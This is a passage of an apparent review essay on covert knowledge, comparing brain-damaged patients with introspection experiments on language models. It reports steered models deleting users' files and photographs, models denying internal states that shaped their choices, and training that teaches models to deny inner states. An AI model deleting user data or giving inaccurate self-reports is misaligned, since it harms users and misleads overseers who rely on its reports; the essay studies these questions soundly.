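| Original | 10,000 | 0.005% | 2.65 | 2.56 |
| Refusal weakened | No correction needed | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The criterion fell by a wide margin whichever row is right. It would have stayed at 0.55 only if the original model had a false-alarm rate of about 55%. The direction of the change in sensitivity, however, depends on the number of control trials. With 100 trials, d′ appears to have risen from 1.34 to 1.81, and with 1,000 it appears to have fallen from 2.05 to 1.81. With about 430, it would not have changed. The published rates are therefore good evidence that the model became less cautious, but they don't show whether its sensitivity rose or fell.

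A change of criterion alone could produce all four rates. If d′ was 1.81 throughout, a model that detects 10.8% of injections should raise a false alarm on about 0.12% of control trials, or one in 860. Such a model would raise no false alarms in 400 control trials about 63% of the time. The original model would then resemble GY, whose very high criterion in yes-no tasks hid much of what he could detect.

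Some injections are easier to detect than others, but the calculation treats them all as equally detectable. With stronger injections, the original model detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. When the evidence varies this much between injections, a single d′ does not describe any particular concept, and the assumption that the evidence is equally spread on both kinds of trial is doubtful. Asking the model for graded ratings would help, as it would with patients.

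Weakening refusal did not improve naming either. The original model named the right concept in 43% of the trials on which it detected an injection (4.6 out of 10.8), and the altered model in 38% (24.1 out of 63.8). In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a small fixed addition to the model's activity. On 100 other concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points, still with no false alarms. A lower criterion could hardly raise detection that much without causing false alarms, so the training probably made the reports more sensitive.

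### Injected pain states

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, then asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished real changes from sham trials no better than chance. Probes distinguished them with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where he calibrated the strength of the changes. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after a real change. Its confidence therefore carried some information that its answer did not, as GR's ratings did on the four-point scale.

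After Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, it classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials correctly. His reported d′ of 5.15 is the value the correction for zeros gives when all 100 trials of each kind are correct.

Later in the year, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested a state with clearer effects on behaviour. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in the activity of several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to three models while they worked on 120 neutral tasks. Here, "pain state" means this pattern of activity, whether or not the model feels anything.

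The pattern changed what the models wrote and chose. Llama 3.1 8B began to describe itself as guilty or worthless. Given a choice between a button that deleted a user's files and one that did nothing, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the files on 38% of trials with the pattern and on none without it. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs on at least 80% of trials in the pain state, but on no more than 29% in a similar sadness state.

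After each task, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed and offered it five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. Qwen2.5-32B never chose pain in 2,880 trials with the pain pattern. In the two smaller models, the rate was also zero in nearly every condition. The only exception in the standard versions was Llama at the highest dose, which chose pain on 4 of 120 trials under one wording of the question. It also chose pain on 3 of the same 120 when it was given only its altered answer, without the pattern.

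The state was still present when the model was questioned. Just before the model reported, a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text remained. Keeping the pattern active during the question made little difference at about the dose Tagliabue and colleagues had used, since no model named pain on more than 1.9% of trials.

The models might have had some evidence of the state but too strict a criterion for reporting it. Ferrara tested this in the smaller models by having them choose between two states, without the option of "nothing". The pattern still did not make them more likely to choose pain, so an overly strict criterion is unlikely to explain why they did not report it. The burning-house experiments did not include this kind of forced choice.

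A more serious difficulty is that "pain" may be a poor name for what the pattern does, and a model could fail to choose the label for that reason. Llama's altered writing contained words for guilt and failure, but none of its 160 completions in that test mentioned physical pain. An unaltered model often classified answers written in the pain state at the highest dose as expressing sadness instead. A poor label cannot explain why all 17,640 reports from the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B stated that nothing had changed.

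Ferrara then trained models to name the state, using 80 of the tasks. He kept the text identical in all conditions so that the models could not learn from their own words. On the other 40 tasks, they named the state correctly every time. But when he tested trained models with patterns that were absent from training, they named at most 6% of them. The training seems to have taught them to attach particular words to particular patterns. This shows that the information could reach their reports, but not that the models already had general knowledge of their own states and were only unable to report it.

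This is the model experiment most similar to the case of PS and the burning house. The state altered the model's choices, but when asked, the model answered that nothing had changed. The evidence is stronger than PS's in some respects, because Ferrara created the state, repeated the test thousands of times and included a forced choice. It is weaker in another, because the model's state has no agreed name, unlike the flames in PS's drawing.

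### Splitting injected concepts

Claude's reports drew on a small part of its activity called the J-space. If reports depend on this part, a model should name an injected concept only when the injection includes it. Researchers tested this on Llama-3.3-70B by dividing each concept's pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, scaling both to the same strength and injecting them separately. The model named the concept on 80% of trials with the J-space part and never with the remainder. A tool that translates a model's activity into English recovered the concept from both.

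The result depends heavily on how many directions are counted as the J-space. When the experimenter first counted only the 200 strongest, the model named about half the concepts from the remainder and none from the J-space part. The expected pattern appeared when the J-space part included 2,000 directions, and the experimenter chose that number after comparing the results for several options. Gurnee and colleagues found far fewer directions, about 25, active at once in Claude. The lens also identifies directions by their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that injecting them led the model to say those words.

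In neutral text, the remainder made the concept word more probable by a factor of almost a million or more, yet the model did not name the concept when asked. The remainder thus affected the model's output without appearing in its report. The factor is less impressive than it looks, because a word with a probability of one in a billion would rise to only about one in a thousand.

The experimenter also joined the J-space part of one concept to the remainder of another. The model named a concept on only 3 of 12 trials, each time the one in the J-space part. If both halves were equally likely to be named, all three would come from the J-space part one time in eight. A convincing version would set the boundary using one set of concepts and test it on another.

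### A star on a chest image

Models also leave out things that they report when the request is broader. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, placed a small yellow star on chest images and asked models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star. When Shin asked it to describe everything in the same images, including anything unexpected, it mentioned the star in nearly all of them.

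The effect was as large with written cases. Shin described scans with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, but in nearly all of them when asked for every significant finding. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, mentioning the second finding in at least 83% of cases under the narrow instructions, and in 96% even when Shin forbade it to mention anything but the nodule.

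All four models that Shin tested with images could tell those with an artificial object from those without one (d′ between 1.38 and 2.32), so their open descriptions were not just guesses that something odd was present. However, GPT-4o claimed to see an artificial object in 36% of images that had none.

Shin compares the omissions to inattentional blindness, as when people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because someone told them to count passes. But when the experimenter asks them afterwards, these people say they did not see the gorilla. Nobody asked GPT-4o such a question in the counting task, so it did not deny anything, unlike the models in Ferrara's experiments.

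Answer length explains some of the omissions. In the written cases, models gave the shortest answers and mentioned the second finding least often when asked a single narrow question. Claude models mentioned it more often when further questions about the nodule lengthened their answers, but OpenAI's models did not.

There is also no sign that the star influenced the rib count, so these results do not show covert knowledge of the star during the task. Asking about the star later in the same conversation would not show it either, because the image is still available to the model, which could find the star for the first time when asked. An indirect test would be better, such as checking whether the star changes the count or makes the model quicker to settle on a related word in a later task that does not mention the image.

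## What must be shown before implicit knowledge is attributed

Before researchers attribute covert knowledge, they must show that the person or model fails to answer a fair question about the information, and that the information still changes some response. Shin's experiment with the star showed neither. The dissociation argument combines the two findings, but it depends on assumptions about both measures.

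### Exhaustive and exclusive measures

A direct measure is exhaustive if it picks up all the relevant information that the person could knowingly use. If it misses some, that information could produce the whole effect on the indirect measure. Yes-no questions and free naming are both poor at picking up all of this information, as the results from GY and from patients with extinction showed.

An indirect measure is exclusive if only covert information affects it, and hardly any are. For example, healthy people have larger skin responses to faces they recognise, and names that PH could read primed him as much as faces did. A measure that isn't exclusive can still be used if an exhaustive direct measure gives a score of zero, because there is then no conscious information to affect it. If the direct score is above zero, conscious information may explain part or all of the indirect effect.

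Requiring chance performance on the direct test can also be too strict, because information a patient is unaware of may help him guess well. In 1988, Reingold and Merikle proposed a test without this requirement. The experimenter compares a direct and an indirect measure that use the same stimuli, responses and scale, and differ only in the question. The main assumption is that people use relevant conscious information at least as well when asked for it directly as when asked something else.

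Let D and I be the observed sensitivities of the direct and indirect measures, and let D(a) and I(a) be the sensitivities that conscious information alone would produce. The assumption is that D(a) ≥ I(a). If covert information never lowers the direct score, then

D ≥ D(a) ≥ I(a)

So if I is greater than D, it is also greater than I(a), and covert information must have contributed.

Greve and Bauer's patient comes close to passing this test. He was much better at choosing the face he had seen earlier when asked which he preferred (a d′ of about 0.74) than when asked which he had seen (0.11). The assumption could still fail, because he might have consciously liked one face a little more without realising that liking was a clue to having seen it. In that case he was aware of the feeling, and only its connection with the earlier photograph was covert.

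Most experiments on patients have not met this standard, because they compare reaction times in milliseconds with accuracy in percentages. Even a clear priming effect may need no more information than patients with prosopagnosia show when they choose the familiar face from a pair, so it does not establish that the indirect measure carried more information than the direct one.

### The information and sensitivity criteria

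In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) examined the evidence that people have a separate system for learning without awareness. They required a test of awareness to ask for the information that actually produced the person's performance (the information criterion) and to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge (the sensitivity criterion).

Experiments on artificial grammars show why the information criterion matters. People study strings of letters that follow a hidden rule, then sort new strings by whether they fit the rule. They do better than chance but cannot state the rule. However, they could succeed by noticing that certain pairs of letters often occur together. If so, they were asked about a rule they never used, and their failure to state it doesn't show whether they were aware of the pairs.

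Asking PC about the flames on the burning house fails the same criterion. To make his choices, he only needed to notice something extra on the left, and he did report this. For patients who called the houses the same, the shading control suggests the experimenter should ask about darkness or symmetry as well as fire.

Short tests often fail the sensitivity criterion. In a contextual cuing experiment, people search for a T among many Ls, and some arrangements recur. They become faster with the recurring arrangements but usually seem unable to recognise them. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of 67 such experiments by Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks. Across the experiments, participants' awareness was slightly but reliably above chance (d = 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22). The average awareness test had a power of about 0.2, so it would miss a real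 effect about four times out of five. SA's 32 trials with neglected numbers have the same weakness.

### Selecting people who appear unaware

When a group scores above chance on the awareness test, researchers often keep only the people who scored at or below chance and look for an indirect effect in them. Shanks objects that this can create apparent evidence of unconscious processing where there is none.

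Suppose 100 people take a forced-choice awareness test of 20 trials, and each has a true success rate of 60%. By chance, about 24 will get 10 or fewer right. Those 24 will average 46%, so they will appear unaware. If everyone also has a priming effect of 30 milliseconds, the researcher will find that effect in the 24 and call it unconscious. But these people are no different from the other 76, and they would average 60% if they took the test again.

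This is regression to the mean. Shanks expresses it with the formula

z(X) = r z(Y)

where z(Y) is a person's awareness score in standard deviations from the group average, z(X) is the expected performance score on the same scale, and r is the correlation between the two. Unless the correlation is perfect, people selected for very low awareness scores will be closer to average in performance.

Shanks also simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance scores both depended on a single quantity, with random error added to each. The two scores had a correlation of 0.28. The simulation included no unconscious processing, yet people with awareness scores of zero or below still averaged 64 on the performance measure, where zero meant no effect. The whole group averaged 101. When he simulated a group in which half the people were unaware, selecting people by their awareness scores produced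 the same pattern, so this method cannot distinguish the two situations.

Shanks applies this to an experiment by Clark and Squire on people with and without amnesia, who heard a sound before a puff of air to the eye. Participants who did badly on a questionnaire about the connection between the two still learned to blink at the sound if it overlapped with the puff, but not if there was a gap between the sound and the puff. With the overlap, the correlation between awareness and learning was close to zero, so the formula predicts that people selected as unaware will learn about as much as everyone else. With the gap, the correlation was about 0.7, so the formula predicts that they will learn much less. He admits he cannot explain why the correlations differed. Two learning systems might explain the difference, but selecting the "unaware" participants adds no evidence that there are two.

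The simplest safeguard is to test the selected people again. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* recommends that researchers also report how reliable their awareness tests are, because many are unreliable. In one pair of memory experiments, the two halves of the awareness test correlated at only 0.15. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin challenged Shanks's objection in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* replies to them.

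Research on neglect is vulnerable to the same problem. Some of Verfaellie's patients could match items on the two sides but picked the left-hand item at chance. If the same scores were used both to single out these patients and to show that they were unaware, they need a second picking test. The problem also applies to single trials. When researchers examine GK's or CW's brain activity on trials where the patient reported no face, the patient may have been faintly aware of the face on some of them.

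*Functional Dissociations vs. Post-Hoc Selection* (2024) argues against selecting trials in this way and recommends looking for functional dissociations between direct and indirect measures. For example, an experimenter might gradually strengthen a stimulus and plot both measures. If priming grew while direct performance fell, no single quantity that improves both could explain the result. Rusconi's patient comes close to this, because the same pairs of digits had opposite effects on the good side and the neglected side.

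### Beliefs and the states beneath them

Even a flawless dissociation shows only that some information affected a response, which leaves open whether the person knew anything. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated, meaning that they combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. For example, a speaker's brain may represent a grammatical rule that makes certain sentences sound wrong. The speaker may also believe that if this rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but the representation will not lead him to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.

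A state could have one of these features without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a blog post that borrows Stich's title, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge such a rule true but never draws the conclusion about Chomsky. In covert knowledge, conscious access is missing or at least in doubt, so integration is the more useful test.

An experimenter could test this in a patient like PS by keeping the drawings and changing the question. Suppose she still insisted that the houses were identical, but reliably chose the one without flames to live in and the burning one as easier to find at night. Information about the fire would then serve two different purposes. A patient who only disliked the extra marks would have no reason to choose the burning house in answer to either question.

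PH's interference effect shows much less integration, since he could not use the same information about occupations to pick out the politician. Blindsight is in between, because GY could choose a target's location when asked but could not reliably avoid choosing it.

Block's superblindsighter would easily pass this test, since he can reason from what he knows about his blind field. But he can also report it, so his knowledge is no longer covert, even though he has no visual experience there. People can usually report information that they can use for any purpose, so the clearest examples of personal knowledge are likely to be poor examples of covert knowledge.

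### The person or a subsystem

A similar tension is central to *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* (Phillips, 2018). Phillips starts from Tyler Burge's view that perception is something an individual does, and that the best evidence for attributing a representation to an individual is its availability to "central coordinating agency", the capacity by which a whole animal directs actions such as eating and navigating. If a patient can use a stimulus in deliberate choices, the patient may be conscious of it but too cautious to say so. If deliberate choices are at chance, caution cannot be the explanation, but the stimulus's remaining effects may belong only to a subsystem.

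Phillips's main example is an experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge. People named the colour of a ring that followed a coloured disc they could not detect. The lighting in the display changed between the two, so that the ring could match either the disc's surface colour or the light the disc had reflected. They responded about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched. The visual system must therefore have allowed for the lighting, which is a sophisticated achievement. But Phillips thinks the disc may only have prepared the visual system to process a similar colour. He compares it to an unseen stimulus that widens the pupils and so makes the next thing easier to see. Such a stimulus helps the person respond, but nobody would say that the person perceived it.

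In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block, 2016), Block defends a more generous standard. He relies on an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues showed pictures of nude men and women to one eye and hid them from awareness by showing a changing pattern to the other. The pictures still attracted or repelled people's attention, broadly in line with their sexual preferences. Block argues that a response that reflects what a person wants is attributable to that person. Phillips replies that pupil size also varies with sexual preference, but changing it is not something a person does. Block answers that pupils also respond to attention and imagery, so their response is less like a simple reflex than Phillips supposes.

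Phillips judges a representation by its role, while Block considers both its role and its content. The difference matters for LF's skin responses, which depended on whether a particular face matched a particular name. That is rich content, but the autonomic nervous system produces sweat without any decision by the person. Phillips makes this objection to other skin-conductance experiments, and it applies equally to LF. He claims only that there is no good reason to think a state is the person's own unless it is available to central agency, not that such availability is necessary for it to be the person's own.

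Berger and Mylopoulos, in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, reply that philosophers draw the line between person and subsystem in competing ways, so an argument that rests on it may be arbitrary. They also deny that perception should be presumed conscious until shown otherwise. In most experiments, they argue, the possibility that a patient is merely cautious is as speculative as the possibility that the perception is unconscious. They point to DF, a patient who can guide her hand by vision without recognising shapes. Her slower movements seem to follow her intentions and not just reflexes, though Phillips suspects that conscious vision guides them.

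Their complaint about arbitrariness is fair, but the cases still differ. DB pointed deliberately, and a patient who picks a house to live in makes a choice, whereas priming and skin responses are not voluntary. A consistent preference in a patient who also failed a fair forced-choice question would therefore be especially valuable evidence, because it would combine voluntary choice with a direct measure that caution cannot distort. In Moore and colleagues' replication, even the preference was rare.

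### Knowing without believing that one knows

In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford described a man who insists that he knows no English history. When pressed to guess dates, he gets several right because he once learned them, though he has forgotten doing so. Radford held that the man knows the dates, although he is not confident enough to believe his answers. Opponents can say either that he believes them without realising it, or that a correct answer he regards as a guess is not knowledge.

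Radford's example is a good reason not to treat low confidence as ignorance. We are persuaded that the man knows the date because he gives it as a result of having learned it. A correct guess in blindsight also has a suitable cause, the stimulus. But Radford's man can produce a date unaided, whereas GY often had to choose between two options, and a signal that makes one option slightly more attractive may be enough for that.

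Reliability also matters. Someone who gets 55.5% of true-or-false questions right has some information about the subject, but no examiner would say that he knows it. The same is true of the patients with prosopagnosia who averaged that score. There is a much better case for saying that DB knew where the target was, because his pointing errors were hardly larger than those of people who could see it. Covert knowledge in the broad sense requires only information that affects a response, and many of the patients' results do not support a stronger description.

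### Standards for belief in language models

Radford's man had once studied the dates, and he and his questioner shared an understanding of what it is to forget them. A questioner has less in common with a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They judge such a state by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which all come in degrees.

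Accuracy requires that the state be mostly right about things the model should know. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet this requirement, classifying over 80% of common facts correctly. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

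Coherence requires opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, and the same verdict when only the wording changes. It can be tested without an answer key, but properties other than truth can also pass the test, such as being something that most Westerners believe. Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, because the direction that separated true from false sentences about cities changed when the sentences contained a negation.

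Use requires that the model rely on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model chooses an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If it relies on its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, then pushing that representation towards false should make it more likely to choose the newspaper. Gekhman and colleagues' probes do well on accuracy, but their experiment did not test use. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of Spanish for French did test it, because the swap changed the model's answers in the way a different belief would.

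A model may still report a belief that passes all four tests. To call the belief covert, researchers must also ask the model a fair direct question and find that the state does not determine the answer. The state then meets the use requirement for other behaviour but not for reports, so a covert belief is at best a partial belief by this standard. Many of the patients' states, such as PH's information about occupations, would also be partial.

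### Which human tests carry over

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. GY's wagers therefore have no simple counterpart in a model. A confidence rating is still useful because it can vary when a yes-or-no answer does not, as it did in one of Ferrara's models.

Forced-choice testing works well with models. Researchers can give a model thousands of trials without boredom or practice affecting its answers, since each conversation can start from the same state. This makes the sensitivity criterion much easier to satisfy than it is with a patient. However, the trials must differ, because a model that always selects its most probable answer will respond identically each time, so repeating a question adds no evidence.

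Priming also has a counterpart in language models, where researchers measure the probability of a word instead of a reaction time. The skin response has no counterpart. A probe looks similar, but researchers calculate its output, whereas sweating is a response of the patient's own body.

Herrmann and Levinstein thought in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs on its own. Ferrara's models chose whether to delete files, and their choices show that behaviour can at least supplement what researchers find inside a model. It is harder to ask of a model whether knowledge belongs to the person or to a subsystem, because it is unclear what would count as a model's central agency. The J-space is one candidate, since reports and flexible reasoning draw on it. On that view, the count that guides line breaks would belong to a subsystem until a question brings it into the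 J-space. But this view attributes knowledge to the model based on its similarity to a theory of human consciousness. Stich's test of integration needs no such theory, because researchers can check directly whether the information combines with new premises.

### Interventions and trained reports

Researchers can change one direction in a language model to identify which state a response depends on and check whether the report depends on the same state. They can also match the strength of a signal across tasks. The closest counterpart in animals is briefly inactivating a monkey's pulvinar, which affects everything the tissue does.

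A drop in performance after such a change is weaker evidence of use than a specific wrong answer that was predicted, such as Victor Hugo in place of García Márquez. Interventions can also create states that never occur naturally, and a model may fail to report such a state because it never had a chance to learn what to call it. Farah's warning about inferences from brain damage applies here too.

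Training creates a separate problem for the direct measure. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how developers adjust a model after its initial training by rewarding answers that users rate highly, which makes it better at telling people what they want to hear. If those answers include denials of inner states, the model may learn to deny having them whether or not it does. Its denials would then not be evidence about what information was available to it.

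Researchers should therefore show that a different state would have produced a different report. For PS, moving the flames to the right tests this. The standard version of Ferrara's Qwen2.5-32B always said that nothing had changed. Because that answer never varied, it contains no information and cannot show that the model lacked access to its state in particular. The forced choices he gave the smaller models are better evidence.

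Further training can help, but as Ferrara's trained models illustrate, success may show only what a model can learn to report. Comparing versions of one model trained to deny, to affirm or to do neither would show how much of a denial comes from training.

Learning also shapes human reports. GY had read papers about his own blindness, and a patient may learn from doctors how to describe a symptom. But people learn to say "I see it" over years of usually saying it when they do see something, so a denial is normally some evidence that the person did not see it.

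### Knowing about a stimulus and knowing about a deficit

Suppose a patient with neglect reliably avoids the burning house but says the two drawings are the same. She has information about the flames, but it doesn't follow that some part of her knows she has neglect. Knowing that takes more than information about one drawing. She would have to register that things on her left keep escaping her notice, which requires comparing what was there with what she noticed. A system can process the flames without making that comparison.

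The two kinds of knowledge vary independently among the patients. LF and PH knew that they could not recognise faces, and also had covert information about the faces in front of them. One of the Mayo Clinic's patients had prosopagnosia for years without knowing it. DB knew that he was blind on the left, but did not know until the experiments that he had information about targets there. GY's bets suggest that he had learned that he had such information about his own blind field.

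Evidence of covert knowledge of a deficit would have to come from behaviour that makes sense only if the person has registered the deficit. After a stroke, some people with a paralysed left arm deny that anything is wrong with it. An experimenter could offer such a patient a small prize for a one-handed task and a larger prize for a two-handed task. A patient who kept choosing the small prize while insisting that both arms worked would be acting on information about the paralysis. The experimenter would have to give the same choice to people who can use both arms, to check that the two-handed task was not simply less appealing. A faster response to a touch on the paralysed arm would not be evidence of covert knowledge of the paralysis, because it would show only that the touch had registered.

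The same distinction applies to the models that answered questions about a black image. The experimenters detected information about the picture in these models. To know that it was inventing an answer, a model would also need information about its own answer and about the fact that nothing in the image supported it. A probe for blank images, however accurate, cannot detect that. Researchers would have to find a state that changes when the model invents an answer but not when it correctly describes the same black image, and then show that altering this state affects what the model does next.
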